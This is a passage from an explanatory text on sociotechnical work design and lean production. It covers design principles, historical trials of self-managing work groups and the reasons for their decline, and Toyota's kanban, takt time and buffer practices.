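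Keeping systems *simple* and their *problems visible* lets users see a fault while they can still do something about it. For example, a payroll program might reject an impossible number of hours as the clerk types it, instead of accepting the figure and printing a wrong payslip four weeks later. Lean production also relies on exposing problems quickly. Simplicity is harder to judge, because a system that is simple for its users may be complicated inside, and then only a specialist can tell what has gone wrong.

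Clegg's view of design as a *social and political process* changes how a designer should interpret resistance. Mumford reports that engineers and technologists in Norway saw some of the work experiments as a threat to their position and status. An outsider who treated their objections as purely technical would have missed this concern. Davis, Hughes and colleagues describe a new treatment for kidney cancer that brings radiologists out of the laboratory to work directly with patients. The treatment changes the balance of power between radiologists and surgeons as well as their tasks. A hospital will probably avoid some disputes in the operating theatre if it decides beforehand who has the final say there.

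The interests of people outside an organisation also shape its work design. Davis, Hughes and colleagues advised several British organisations on hybrid working, split between home and office. One financial services firm with strong local ties prioritised redesigning its office so that employees would keep coming into town and using the local businesses. The firm would not have identified that requirement by analysing only its own work processes.

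*Ownership by managers and users* means that the people who will run and use a system should decide what it is for and how it changes, instead of receiving it from an IT department or supplier. Users know things about the work that designers do not, and people are more likely to maintain and improve something they regard as theirs. Leeds University Business School's *Socio-technical systems theory* defines "user" to include all key stakeholders, which can be hard to apply. In the hybrid working projects, the list of affected people grew to include spouses, children, landlords, home insurers and transport providers. A firm can ask such people for their views, but they cannot all own its office plan, so someone still has to choose whose agreement the design requires.

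*Evaluation* requires a firm to choose its criteria, because joint optimisation does not specify them. McKay and colleagues warn that the parties may not realise how much their criteria differ. A manager may want the fastest service from the fewest resources, while a waiter may want a system that is easy to use and brings in tips. They recommend asking each group for its criteria when comparing designs. The choice of measure also influences behaviour, so staff at a help desk that counts closed calls will tend to close calls too early.

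### A restaurant replaces its order pads

McKay and colleagues apply the list to Pizza Pizzazz, an invented chain that is considering digital ordering. Separate teams now greet customers, wait at table, run the bar, cook and clean, each under its own supervisor. Waiters carry paper orders to the kitchen, which makes pizzas to order. In the proposed system, customers find their own table and use a tablet or phone to order and pay. A central kitchen prepares the pizzas, and a few staff with transferable skills heat and serve them, each looking after a table from start to finish.

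Because design is systemic, the chain has to consider training, wages, tips, the supply of pizzas and the number of staff, even if it set out only to buy software. It also has to look for choices. It could introduce digital ordering and go on making fresh pizzas, for example, because tablets do not require a central kitchen. McKay and colleagues compare only the two complete packages, so it is difficult to tell which of the expected gains come from the software.

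The content principles give mixed results. The proposed system integrates the service better, because an order no longer passes between teams. Customers take over some of the staff's work by typing their own orders, so the division of tasks includes them as well as employees and machines. The chain would share tips equally, which fits the expectation that staff will help one another but also lets slower workers rely on faster ones. The design looks simpler to customers and staff, but it depends on payment systems, phones and deliveries from the central kitchen, and a failure in any of them could stop the service. The software fixes how staff do each task, though they have more freedom than before to decide who does it.

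The process principles are harder for the chain to follow. Under them, staff should help to design and own the system, but one of its main benefits to the chain is a lower wage bill. A waiter who expects to lose the job has good reason to oppose the design, even if it works well. Staff are unlikely to feel ownership unless the chain offers them something, such as a promise to reduce numbers only as people leave or a share of the savings.

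Two of the content principles also conflict. Integrating the process lets each employee see the whole service and notice a wider range of problems. But controlling problems at source takes knowledge, and McKay and colleagues argue that all-rounders working with ready-made food will have less of it. The present kitchen staff know that pizzas sell better on warm evenings, so they can prepare extra dough or ask the waiters to steer customers towards other dishes. If the pizza oven fails, they can use their ingredients for pasta and salads, whereas an employee who reheats delivered pizzas has none of these options.

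An example with invented figures shows when each principle should take priority. Suppose specialists can solve on the spot 90% of the problems within their own team's work but only 30% of those that involve two teams, such as drinks that arrive long after the food. All-rounders can solve 60% of either kind, so they solve 12 of the 20 problems that occur in an evening. The specialists solve 15 if 5 of the problems involve two teams, but only 9 if 15 do. The two designs perform equally well when half the problems involve two teams. A manager could therefore record problems for a few weeks before choosing a design, or keep one skilled cook and let everyone else work from start to finish.

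McKay and colleagues propose testing the two designs in a computer simulation where each employee and customer follows set rules. They expect the specialists to do better on ordinary and busy nights and when a customer has a food allergy, and the all-rounders to do better on quiet nights and when someone is off sick. These are predictions about a fictional restaurant, so the example shows how to apply the list but is not evidence that applying it leads to better results.

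### Criticisms and replies

Clegg wrote that the principles were necessary but not sufficient for a substantial contribution to design practice, and that they needed supporting methods and tools. It is easy to accept that they are not sufficient, but "necessary" seems too strong, because plenty of firms must have introduced useful systems without hearing of the principles. In Clegg's defence, such firms may often have followed the same ideas under other names.

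A common complaint is that the principles are too abstract. According to Psych Safety's summary, Cherns's set leaves the hard details of any particular case open, and the restaurant example supports this. After going through all 19 principles, McKay and colleagues do not say which design the chain should choose, and they say they can hardly comment on the need for multidisciplinary education. Clegg replied that the principles offer ideas for debate and a way to work through a design in detail. That is a reasonable use, though more modest than the word "principle" suggests, and they work best as a list of questions that a design team might otherwise forget to ask.

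This also makes them hard to test, since supporters can blame a failure on a neglected principle, much as they can with joint optimisation. Researchers can test some of the principles separately. *Advancing socio-technical systems thinking* (Davis, Challenger and colleagues, 2014) cites research linking employees' chance to solve problems at source with higher productivity, motivation and well-being. That supports one principle but doesn't show whether the whole list is useful. A better test would give several design teams the same brief, supply only half of them with the principles, and compare the resulting systems after a year of use.

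Much of the practical work instead looks back at failures. Davis, Challenger and colleagues describe organisations with a hexagon of goals, people, technology, buildings, culture and processes, and applied it to the crowd crush at Hillsborough football stadium in Sheffield in 1989, which killed 97 people. They link a culture preoccupied with hooliganism to goals that put security before safety, and these to poor communication between agencies, untrained reactions, failing radios and an outdated ground. Other researchers reached broadly similar conclusions using another method, Accimap. This agreement is reassuring, but an official inquiry had already investigated the disaster, and connections are much easier to find once the outcome is known. Davis, Challenger and colleagues accept this and urge researchers to use the approach to predict problems in future events.

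The most serious criticism is that the people who build technology seldom use the principles. Gordon Baxter of the University of St Andrews writes in *Socio-technical Systems* that most developers still treat the social and technical sides separately. Davis, Hughes and colleagues concede in 2025 that the approach is "not yet mainstream". Their evidence is a low and steady number of Google searches for its terms, which is a poor measure of what engineers do, but Baxter's account supports the same conclusion. Davis, Challenger and colleagues criticise their own field because much of its work has adapted jobs to new IT or persuaded users to accept it, with little influence on the IT itself. They see signs of change, as IT specialists have begun to adopt sociotechnical methods.

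An Australian project shows why this is difficult. In 2021 engineers began developing Quenda-bot, a robot that drills and drives long screws into timber boards. It could not move safely around a building site by itself, so it had to work with people, and sociotechnical researchers joined the team. The engineers and researchers first had to agree on what words such as "autonomy" and "joint optimisation" meant. According to Davis, Hughes and colleagues, people working with the robot installed 300 mm screws faster and more accurately than experienced workers. They attribute much of the improvement in the robot's prospects to the mixture of disciplines, though they had no robot designed without the sociotechnical researchers to compare it with. The team also broke one of the principles by consulting people from the industry but no construction workers, partly because the project was short and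 partly because robots were a sensitive subject in a unionised industry.

Some researchers have responded to such problems by revising the principles. Ken Eason and Patrick Waterson reassessed Clegg's set in 2018. In *A Synthesis of Sociotechnical Principles for System Design* (2020), Imanghaliyeva, Thompson and colleagues compared sets produced by eight authors or groups over seventy years, merged them into one, and used it to judge existing ergonomics methods. A single list is easier to teach, but it would not have helped the Quenda-bot team agree on its vocabulary or find construction workers to consult. *Sociotechnical Systems Design for the Digital Coal Mines* suggests instead that the principles remain relevant and that the methods for applying them fell behind.

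The two groups of reviewers collaborated on Imanghaliyeva, Walker and colleagues' *70 years of sociotechnical systems (STS) principles for systems design* (2020). According to the paper, a core value of the tradition is the belief that the right choices can improve productivity, satisfaction and safety together. Sometimes they can, as in Durham, but the restaurant saves on wages at the expense of some of its staff. In a case like that, the principles can only help the parties recognise the conflict early.

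Davis, Hughes and colleagues now suggest that sociotechnical specialists should supply expert solutions and also act as facilitators, who help engineers, managers and users understand one another. They are trying this in a British research centre for surgical technology. Surgeons there map what a new device will require of staff, training and operating rooms before the health service adopts it. Operations with some devices initially take longer, so a hospital that bought one to shorten its waiting list could lengthen it. The centre has also found that the health service adopts "plug and play" devices more easily, even when they are less innovative, because they fit its existing roles and routines. A manufacturer that wants quick sales therefore has good reason to design for the present organisation rather than ask whether a different one would work better.

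## What happened when other workplaces tried self-managing groups

Employers were as reluctant as hospitals to adopt practices that did not fit their existing roles. From the 1950s, researchers and managers tried self-managing groups in cotton mills, paper mills, coal mines and factories. Many of the trials went well at first, but most of those checked years later had ended, and few had spread beyond their original sites.

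### Loom sheds in Ahmedabad

One of the earliest trials outside mining began in 1953 in the cotton mills of Ahmedabad, in western India. Automatic looms had not improved performance, and A. K. Rice, a Tavistock consultant, went to help. In Trist's account, Rice only suggested, through an interpreter, that a group of workers might look after a group of looms. The workers came back the next day with their own scheme and asked the managers to let them try it.

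Each group took charge of a set of looms. The mill had previously restricted each category of worker to its own tasks, but group members now divided the tasks among themselves. Their bonus depended on the quantity and quality of the whole group's cloth, so pay and organisation changed together, as they had in Durham. According to Junge, in *From Ahmedabad to TCBL*, Rice's design was introduced at three more sites in the 1950s and 1960s. Some were non-automatic sheds, where working methods had come from Lancashire with the looms and had hardly changed in 75 years.

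The Tavistock's figures for efficiency and cloth quality run from 1954 to 1970. Performance improved at all four sites, and it was still better at three when Rice's colleague Eric Miller followed them up in the 1970s. Miller thought the size of the gain depended on how well a site had been doing beforehand. This is a reason for caution, because mills tend to call in consultants when results are unusually bad, and such results often improve somewhat anyway.

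Accounts of what became of the groups conflict. Trist, drawing on Miller, writes that the automatic sheds kept the groups and their high performance, while the non-automatic sheds gradually returned to conventional working. Training had lapsed, new middle managers knew little about the scheme, and senior managers were busy with marketing and diversification. But Mumford (2006), in *The story of socio-technical design*, says that when Rice visited in 1963, he found the old methods back in place because a new management did not want to give up power. She cites a 1953 work by Rice for this visit, so her citation, at least, contains an error, and Miller's longer record is more reliable.

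Miller's record also poses a problem for the theory. Trist mentions more than one non-automatic shed, but only one site had lost its gains, so at least one shed seems to have stayed more productive after its groups had decayed. Group working alone could not explain that, though better training, the bonus or changes in the cloth might.

How willingly the workers took part is also in dispute. Trist says that the Communist Party of India sent members to the city to agitate against the experiment, and that the employees stood by it despite threats to their families. *Disorganizing through texts* (2019) uses archives to recover voices that Rice's published account suppressed, and questions supporters' claim that the theory applies generally. *Revealing violence in the structure of sociotechnical systems theory* (2026) also examines this history.

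The groups did not spread to the city's other mills. When Trist asked about this in 1976, the leader of the textile workers' union said that the other owners did not want to share power.

### Four experiments in Norway

The Norwegian industrial democracy programme, which had a plan for spreading its results, began after the left wing of the trade union movement demanded workers' control in 1962. The employers' and union confederations asked an institute headed by Einar Thorsrud to investigate, and he brought in the Tavistock. The researchers first studied the workers' directors whom the law already required on the boards of state-owned firms. Their interviews suggested that people valued these directors as a democratic check. But even the outstanding ones had no effect on alienation or performance on the shop floor, so the researchers proposed giving workers a direct say over their own jobs.

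The programme's committee chose paper and metalworking, two industries that were doing badly and mattered to the economy. Four field experiments followed, at a wire-drawing mill, the Hunsfoss paper mill (where the nine-step analysis originated), a factory making electric heaters and a fertiliser plant. The researchers thought Norway was close to ideal for the trial because it was small and egalitarian, the two confederations had stable relations, and their leaders knew one another.

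Three of the four experiments lasted. The researchers had expected other Norwegian firms to copy these prominent sites, but the firms did not, and Trist calls the sites "encapsulated". Mumford reports that Norwegian workers generally believed any change inspired by management must be for the worse.

The approach spread much further in Sweden, where between 500 and 1,000 projects were under way by 1973. That total includes small improvements as well as large ones, so the number of self-managing groups must have been lower. Trist explains that younger, better educated Swedes were refusing the dullest jobs by staying away or quitting, and that recruiting workers from southern Europe had created social problems. Swedish employers thus had a labour shortage that better jobs might relieve, which probably persuaded them more than the Norwegian results did.

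### The Rushton mine

In the United States, Trist's team returned to coal mining. In 1973 the presidents of the United Mine Workers and the Rushton mining company in Pennsylvania agreed to sponsor an 18-month project. A committee of managers and union representatives designed it with the researchers, and the Ford Foundation sponsored an independent evaluation by Paul Goodman of Carnegie-Mellon University.

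*Quality of Work Projects in the 1980's* (Goodman, 1980) describes the design of the mine experiment. In the experimental section, the crews directed their own daily production, while the foreman concentrated on safety, planning and links with the rest of the mine. Each man was to learn the other jobs in his crew, and could change jobs without the formal bidding that the union contract required. Everybody in the section earned the top rate. Two support men, who laid track and brought supplies, permanently joined each crew of six. The miners took courses in safety, mining law, ventilation and roof control. Managers judged the section as a whole so that crews on different shifts would have less reason to compete. A small joint committee heard any grievance that the section could not settle.

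Over three years Goodman, the outside evaluator, found slight improvements in productivity and better attitudes, safety practices, skills and knowledge. Trist, who had helped to run the project, calls the results comparable to those in Britain. That seems generous, since even the most cautious calculation for Durham gave the composite crew a 22% lead, and Goodman's judgement is safer.

Even a slight gain should be interpreted with care, because adding two men to a crew of six gives it a third more labour. The real increase was smaller, since support men had already come to the sections when there was work for them, but some of any rise in output could have come from having them there all the time. Paying everyone the top rate also added to the wage bill.

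The project broke down when it expanded. The growing mine opened a second autonomous section. Experienced miners bid for places there, but withdrew at the last moment to stay with a foreman, who then left them. Some of the places went to inexperienced recruits, who started on the top rate. Nobody had broken the seniority rules, but miners outside the experiment already resented its privileges, and this issue split the union. An attempt to extend the system to the whole mine failed.

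Trist blames part of this on the research design. The mine and the sponsors would support the project only as a classical experiment, which meant changing one part of the mine and keeping it separate from the rest. This gives better evidence than changing everything at once, but at Rushton it also created a favoured group whose neighbours worked under the old rules.

### Evidence from comparison groups and reviews

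The most informative single test is a field experiment in a British factory, reported in *Outcomes of Autonomous Workgroups* (1986). Toby Wall, Nigel Kemp, Paul Jackson and Chris Clegg compared self-managing groups with employees under conventional supervision, measuring both repeatedly over several years. People in the groups became more satisfied with the work itself and stayed that way, but their satisfaction with pay and conditions rose only temporarily. The researchers found no demonstrable effect on motivation, commitment to the company, mental health, work performance or the number of people who chose to leave, although dismissals increased.

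The company still gained, because it needed fewer supervisors. Suppose 100 operators and 8 supervisors produce 1,000 cases a day. If the operators take over most of the supervision and the factory keeps only 2 supervisors, output per employee rises from 9.3 to 9.8 cases, or about 6%, though no operator works any faster. Eliminating labour was one of the causes Kelly had proposed. Satisfaction rose but individual performance did not, which is evidence against the claim that people produce more because they enjoy their jobs more.

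Morgeson lists this experiment as having mixed results. The list includes seven studies of team-based work, of which three had positive results, three mixed and one negative. Morgeson infers that some organisations may have adopted teams they didn't need because teams were fashionable.

Earlier reviews were more favourable. In 1982 William Pasmore and his co-authors collected 134 studies of sociotechnical projects. For each outcome, such as productivity, absence or attitudes, most of the studies that measured it reported an improvement. But many of the trials had no comparison group, and few had altered the technology, so they tested a change in the social system more than joint design. The people who ran the trials also often wrote them up, and had little reason to publish disappointing results. If half of all trials succeed, for example, and researchers publish 80% of the successes but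 only 20% of the rest, then out of 100 trials, 40 successes and 10 others will be published. A reviewer who counts the published trials will find a success rate of 80%.

Goodman's summary of the American projects of the 1970s is more restrained. In their first three or four years, most raised job satisfaction and reduced absence, lateness and turnover. Productivity rose in about half and stayed the same in the rest.

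In 1989 Rafik Beekun combined the statistics from earlier studies to find out which kinds of project did best. Productivity rose more where the groups were fully autonomous, where workers also received more money, and where the project took place outside the United States. The effect of money again fits Kelly's argument. Projects that also changed the technology had smaller gains in productivity and smaller reductions in absence and staff turnover, which Beekun called escape behaviour.

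This last result is a problem for sociotechnical theory, which predicts the largest gains from changing both machines and jobs. One possible explanation is that new machinery disrupts production while people learn to use it. Another is that a firm can change its machines and jobs in the same year without designing them together. Still, Beekun's comparison is a reason not to assume that full sociotechnical redesign outperforms reorganising jobs alone.

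Beekun also found that the gains did not simply wear off with time. However, projects that were going badly may have ended sooner, which would leave the more successful ones to be measured in later years.

### Why successful trials seldom spread

In one large organisation, only two of 90 work teams survived. Goodman found a similar pattern when he went back to projects that were at least five years old. At least three-quarters had stopped functioning, and none survived in a workplace with a trade union.

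Projects often depended on one sponsor. When that person left the firm or became interested in something else, there might be nobody with the authority to defend the new arrangements. The original members had usually received thorough training, but most projects had no means of teaching newcomers how the groups worked. The failure to train newcomers had also contributed to the decline of group working in Ahmedabad's non-automatic sheds.

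Managers also had reasons to want control back, even from groups that performed well. The Standard Motor Company in Coventry developed its own system of group working independently of the Tavistock. In the early 1950s it had 12,000 workers and only 70 foremen. At its car plant, 15 large "gangs" negotiated their own bonuses and decided who did which job. Trist reports that over five years the company increased its market share and paid much higher wages than its competitors, with lower unit costs. Management later strongly opposed the system. Pasmore, Winby and colleagues (2018), writing in *Reflections*, reached a similar conclusion about American companies such as General Motors and Monsanto. They argue that leaders who feared giving workers more control blocked the spread of group working despite good evidence for it.

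Some workers were resentful too. Trist suggests that people attack innovations out of unconscious envy, a psychoanalytic idea that would be hard to test. At Rushton a simpler explanation is enough, because the men outside the experiment could see that others had better terms. Goodman writes that local union leaders who spent a lot of time with managers on a joint project lost the trust of some members, and that national unions, which had approved the projects as temporary experiments, might not want to make the new rules permanent.

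A group that changes while its surroundings stay the same is also under constant pressure to change back. In the late 1960s several companies opened new plants built around self-managing groups, often with a third fewer people than conventional plants. These plants generally got better results, though their employees were carefully selected and mostly volunteers. Trist writes that most of them regressed somewhat under pressure from the rest of the company. Other units in the same firm mostly rejected their example, while visitors from other firms borrowed from it quite freely. Philips had similar trouble with its experimental sites.

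Trist and Goodman recommended different remedies. Trist thought that small innovations would not survive unless the whole organisation moved in the same direction, starting with a shared philosophy at the top. Goodman also wanted every level of the company and the union to commit before anything began, but he advised changing the work itself in small steps over five to ten years, so that the rest of the organisation could adjust to each one. He added that projects needed a lasting financial reward, because those relying only on more interesting work had not succeeded.

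Shell had already tried something close to Trist's remedy in Britain. From 1965 it worked out a new management philosophy with the Tavistock and discussed it at residential conferences with about 6,000 employees, from the board to the shop floor. After about four years, difficulties within the company and the industry stalled the changes and reversed some of them. Shell companies in other countries took up the approach. Commitment throughout an organisation may well help, but here it did not protect the project from events outside the project itself.

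### Did the groups fail, or did they lose support?

Advocates tend to blame organisations for failing to sustain groups that worked well, which is reasonable in some cases. Some of the 90 teams had done well economically before they faded out, and the Standard Motor gangs were productive for years. Most of Goodman's ten reasons why projects ended also concern conditions outside the groups, such as lost sponsors, a sudden change in demand, conflicting values or trouble within the union.

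One of the ten is that the extra responsibility of group work pleased people at first but seemed to matter less to them over time. There are other signs that some groups did not work very well. Productivity stayed flat in half of the American projects. At one of the Ahmedabad sites, group members cooperated less, identified less with their group, and performed worse than those at the original site. Junge attributes this to how the mill introduced the groups there.

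"Lack of support" can be used to excuse any failure, so the explanation needs a test. If it is right, groups should survive more often where their surroundings are stable and favourable. Some evidence for this comes from Ahmedabad, where the site with the steadiest market kept both its groups and its results. A second test would compare how long self-managing groups and other management programmes last. If three-quarters of quality campaigns or new bonus schemes also disappear within five or six years, Goodman's figure reflects how briefly firms keep management programmes in general and is weak evidence about self-management.

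Needing support is also a drawback in itself. A firm whose managers change every three years gets limited value from a design that works only while a particular manager protects it. The results of Wall and his co-authors suggest why protection is hard to find. If much of the saving comes from having fewer supervisors, the groups depend on the goodwill of people whose jobs they threaten. Others may benefit too little to fight for them, especially if output per operator has not changed.

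### The decline after 1980

These causes explain why individual projects ended, but interest had grown in the 1950s and 1960s despite similar causes. Mumford explains the later decline mainly by the labour market. In the 1970s industry was expanding and firms feared losing staff, so they had a practical reason to offer better jobs. Individuals at the top of companies started most of the projects, with little support from the rest of the organisation. When recession came and labour shortages ended, companies lost much of their reason to continue.

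Few unions embraced the movement, though their support might have kept it going. French unions saw job redesign as another way to exploit workers, and most American unions suspected it would weaken them. In Italy, the unions pushed for new forms of work, and companies such as Olivetti and Fiat agreed to experiments. After the economic crisis of 1974, Italian managers began restoring the old Taylorist methods to break the unions.

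The movement also lost its organisers. An international Quality of Working Life Council had spread the idea through meetings, courses and books. Its members disbanded it in the early 1980s so that a younger group could take over, but they had not prepared one. By 1980, Goodman already expected a decline because American government funding had fallen and the labour movement as a whole had shown little interest. Trist, speaking the same year, thought society was becoming more favourable to sociotechnical change.

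Mumford's explanation fits the Swedish experience, in which group working spread quickly once employers could not fill dull jobs. The approach could still work in the 1980s, when she helped run successful projects at Rolls-Royce, ICI and the American computer maker Digital, involving future users in redesigning their departments before a new computer system arrived. But most companies now wanted lower costs and higher share prices, and saw sociotechnical projects as expensive and risky.

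Companies turned to other methods, including business process reengineering and lean production. Reengineering redesigned a process from end to end and, as Pasmore and colleagues observe, left managers firmly in control. Lean production, which spread through car plants in the 1980s, also organised people in teams.

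## How lean production works

Lean production grew out of Toyota's efforts to build cars without the money or the market that mass production required. In 1950 Eiji Toyoda, an engineer from the company's founding family, set out to study Ford's Rouge plant in Detroit. Toyota had made 2,685 cars in thirteen years, while the Rouge made 7,000 a day (Womack, Jones and Roos, *The Machine That Changed the World*, 1990). Japanese buyers wanted small numbers of many kinds of vehicle, from luxury cars to farm trucks. Toyoda and his production engineer, Taiichi Ohno, decided that copying Detroit's methods would not work.

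Pressing body panels was one obstacle. A press shapes a sheet of steel between two heavy dies, and in Western plants specialists typically needed a full day to change the dies for a different panel. Large producers avoided the problem by keeping a set of presses on one panel for months. Toyota could afford only a few press lines for the entire car, so Ohno spent about ten years making the change quicker. By the late 1950s ordinary press workers did it in three minutes. Ohno discovered that panels cost less in small batches than in huge ones, because Toyota no longer paid to store them and assembly workers noticed a bad panel almost at once, before the presses had made thousands more.

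The system also depended on a bargain with the workforce. Sales collapsed at the end of 1949, and Toyota dismissed a quarter of its employees after a long dispute in which its president resigned. Toyota guaranteed the remaining workers lifetime employment and pay that rose steeply with seniority. In return, they agreed to move between jobs and help improve the work.

### The name "lean production"

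Toyota had worked out the main principles of lean production by the early 1960s. According to a company museum film, transcribed in Lean Blog's *The Video From the Toyota Museum in Nagoya, Japan* (2022), the world became interested after the 1973 oil crisis, from which Toyota recovered faster than other car makers. In the 1980s the International Motor Vehicle Program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology set out to explain the Japanese firms' lead. It raised $5 million from car makers, parts suppliers and governments, and surveyed about ninety assembly plants. One of its researchers, John Krafcik, coined the term "lean production".

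Womack and colleagues, who led the programme, call the system lean because it uses less of everything than mass production: half the human effort in the factory, half the space, half the investment in tools and half the engineering hours for a new product. They first compared a General Motors plant at Framingham, Massachusetts, with Toyota's plant at Takaoka in Japan. They then added NUMMI, a California plant that the two companies owned jointly and Toyota managed.

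| | GM Framingham, 1986 | Toyota Takaoka, 1986 | NUMMI, 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly hours per car, adjusted for differences in product and tasks | 31 | 16 | 19 |
| Assembly defects per 100 cars | about 130 | 45 | 45 |
| Assembly space (square feet per car per year) | 8.1 | 4.8 | 7.0 |
| Typical stock of parts | 2 weeks | 2 hours | 2 days |

Four-fifths of NUMMI's workers had worked for General Motors on the same site, which Womack and colleagues took as proof that the system could work outside Japan. But General Motors' Framingham plant was the worst American-owned plant in their survey. By 1989 the average American-owned plant needed 48% more effort than its Japanese rivals, so the claim that lean production takes "half the human effort" fits the widest gap better than the average one. Womack and colleagues still presented lean production as a method that any industry in any country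 could adopt.

### Takt time and levelled production

A lean factory matches its pace to customer demand using **takt time**, the available working time divided by the number of units customers want. If a shift lasts 27,000 seconds (seven and a half hours) and customers want 450 cars per shift, the takt time is 60 seconds, so a car must leave the line every minute. If demand falls to 360 cars, the takt time rises to 75 seconds and managers redistribute the tasks. A section with 600 seconds of work on each car then needs eight people instead of ten.

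Toyota also tries to keep the mix of work even, a practice called levelled production, or *heijunka*. Suppose 300 of the 450 cars are saloons and 150 are estates. If the factory made all the saloons first, the people who make estate seats would have nothing to do for five hours and far too much for the rest of the shift. If it repeats the sequence saloon, saloon, estate, they supply one set every three minutes all day. Hampson (1999), in *Lean Production and the Toyota Production System*, writes that levelling also means matching the workload to what people and machines can do.

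### Just-in-time supply and kanban cards

Under just-in-time production, each process makes only what the next one needs, when and in the amount needed. Toyota achieves this with a pull system, in which workers at one process replace the parts they have used by getting more from the process before it. Toyota's *Modernization of Facilities* calls the early version the "supermarket method". The company later added a card, or *kanban*, that gives the part's name, number and quantity.

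Each full container of parts has a card. When a worker starts using the container, its card goes back to the process that makes the part, as an order for one more container. That process makes nothing without a card, so the number of cards in circulation sets a limit on the stock. The formula is:

cards = demand per hour × lead time in hours × (1 + safety margin) ÷ parts per container

The lead time is how long a full container takes to arrive after the card goes back. If the line uses 60 parts an hour, the lead time is half an hour, the safety margin is 10% and a container holds five parts, the number of cards is 60 × 0.5 × 1.1 ÷ 5 = 6.6, which the factory rounds up to seven. Toyota's own formula similarly raises the average demand during a cycle by a constant factor, as Co and Moosa explain in *Overplanning Factor in Toyota's Formula for Computing the Number of Kanban* (1997).

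Seven cards allow at most 35 parts, enough for 35 minutes. If the process that makes the part cuts its lead time to 15 minutes, the formula gives 3.3, so four cards are enough. Ohno's quick die changes therefore mattered to the whole system, because a press that takes a day to change over cannot replace five parts in half an hour.

### Stopping the line when a fault appears

Toyota's second main idea, *jidoka*, is that work should stop as soon as something goes wrong. Toyota traces it to Sakichi Toyoda, the founder of the Toyota group, whose power loom of 1896 stopped by itself when a thread broke. Nobody had to watch the loom, and it did not go on weaving faulty cloth. On an assembly line, workers do the same by pulling a cord when they find a defect or fall behind. A display board called an *andon* lights up to show where the trouble is.

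The team leader usually answers the call and decides whether to fix the fault on the spot or pass it on. A problem still unsolved after a set period, usually five days, goes to the group leader, according to Lean Blog's *How Toyota Leaders React to Mistakes* (2024). Fujio Cho, a former president of Toyota, recalls in *Build a Culture of Stopping to Fix Problems* that when a fault stopped the line, Ohno wanted a solution by the next morning, because a factory that makes a car every minute will have the same fault again the next day.

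At a takt of 60 seconds, a four-minute stop means four fewer cars are built. If a fault affects every car and goes uncorrected for an hour, 60 defective cars go down the line, and repair workers may then have to strip out seats and trim to reach the fault. At Framingham, only senior managers could stop the line, except for safety reasons, and Womack and colleagues found a large area there full of finished cars waiting for repair. At Takaoka, every worker could stop the line, but it hardly ever stopped, because workers and engineers had already removed most of the causes of stoppages.

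They look for causes by asking "why?" about five times. Suppose a door seal comes loose because a clip has snapped. The clip was brittle because the mould was too cold, the mould was cold because its heater had failed, and the heater had failed because nobody was responsible for inspecting it. Replacing the clip repairs only that car, so they also add the heater to the maintenance round to prevent the fault from coming back.

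### Standardised work and continuous improvement

Teams need an agreed way of doing each job so that they can notice when something is abnormal. A standard work chart lists the steps of a job in order, with the time for each. For fitting a wiper motor, it might allow 8 seconds to fetch the motor, 10 to position it, 24 for four bolts, 6 to connect the plug and 5 to check it. The total of 53 seconds fits within the 60-second takt. If the job starts to take 66 seconds, the team knows that something has changed, perhaps because of a worn tool or a bad batch of bolts.

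Hampson writes that workers must follow the charts closely, and that a team leader or a higher manager must approve any change. If a worker finds that moving the motors to a nearer shelf saves four seconds, the leader can approve the idea and rewrite the chart, and everyone who does the job then uses the new method. This is *kaizen*, or continuous improvement. The Lean Enterprise Institute writes in *Toyota Production System* that the system improves through repeated rounds of standardised work and kaizen.

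Kaizen aims to remove three kinds of waste. *Muda* is activity that adds nothing for the customer, such as waiting, rework, needless movement or excess stock. *Mura* is unevenness, as when one station is idle and the next is rushed. *Muri* is overburden, or pushing people or machines beyond their capacity.

Toyota follows the same order when it automates. It wants people to do a job by hand, improve it and simplify it until anyone can do it before engineers build it into a machine. Womack and colleagues drew a similar lesson from their survey. The most efficient plant in the world automated 34% of its assembly steps, while the most automated plant, in Europe, automated 48% and needed 70% more effort. The researchers concluded that poorly organised high-technology plants added about one technician or service worker for every line worker they saved.

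### Teams with a leader

Ohno organized workers into teams and gave each team a stretch of the line and a set of assembly steps. He replaced the foreman, who in a mass-production plant gave orders but did no assembly, with a team leader who also worked on the line and filled in for absent members. He later made the teams responsible for cleaning, minor tool repairs and quality checks, which specialists did in a mass-production plant, and set aside time for them to suggest improvements.

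Members learn all the jobs in their team so that they can rotate and cover for one another. This takes a good deal of training. In the programme's survey, new production workers received about 380 hours in Japanese plants in Japan and 370 in Japanese-run plants in North America, compared with 173 in Europe and 46 in American-owned plants in North America. On average, the American-owned plants had 67 job classes and the plants in Japan had 12.

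Managers at Takaoka also shared information that managers in older plants tended to keep to themselves. Andon boards visible from every workstation showed the day's target, cars made so far, equipment breakdowns, staff shortages and the overtime needed. Anyone who knew how to help with a problem could see where it was.

### Why lean factories remove buffers

A buffer is stock or time between two steps that lets one continue when the other stops. Suppose two linked stations each run 90% of the time and stop independently. Without a buffer, cars move only when both stations are running, which happens 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of the time. With a large buffer, the second station can draw on the stock while the first is stopped, and the first can add to it while the second is stopped, so the pair runs close to 90% of the time. On a shift that could produce 450 cars, this raises output from about 364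 cars to nearly 405.

The loss grows quickly as a line gets longer. Ten stations with no buffers, each running 90% of the time, would all be running at once only 35% of the time. Mass producers therefore kept extra stock, workers and space to prevent one stoppage from halting the whole line.

But a buffer also hides problems. If 300 parts are waiting between two stations that handle 60 an hour, and workers use the oldest first, a new faulty part takes five hours to reach the second station. By then the first station may have made 300 faulty parts. With 35 parts waiting, the delay is 35 minutes. People also have less reason to find out why the first station keeps breaking down if the buffer lets the second keep working each time.

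Lean managers remove the buffer on purpose. In the kanban example, they might take away one of the seven cards, leaving 30 parts, exactly half an hour's supply with no margin. If a late delivery stops the line, the team looks for the cause and removes it. Managers can then take away another card to expose the next problem. In the Lean Enterprise Institute's *The Birth of Lean*, a manager at Daihatsu, another car maker, recalls that before Ohno began visiting his plant in the 1970s, he had not thought about how keeping fewer parts beside the line could encourage improvement.

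The advantage comes from making the stations more reliable. If repeated repairs raise each station from 90% to 99%, the pair runs 98% of the time with no buffer, producing about 441 cars. With stations at 90%, even a large buffer could not keep the line running more than 90% of the time. But until the repairs succeed, the factory loses output every time a station stops. Hampson notes that firms often recover this output with overtime at the end of the shift, which works as a buffer outside normal hours.

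Toyota keeps some buffers. The 35 parts in the kanban example are a small one, and Toyota says it stocks the minimum number of parts needed to assemble a car as soon as an order arrives. In the early 1990s, its Kyushu plant went further, using a series of short assembly lines with buffers between them instead of one long line, so a stoppage on one did not halt the others.

### What a group can still decide

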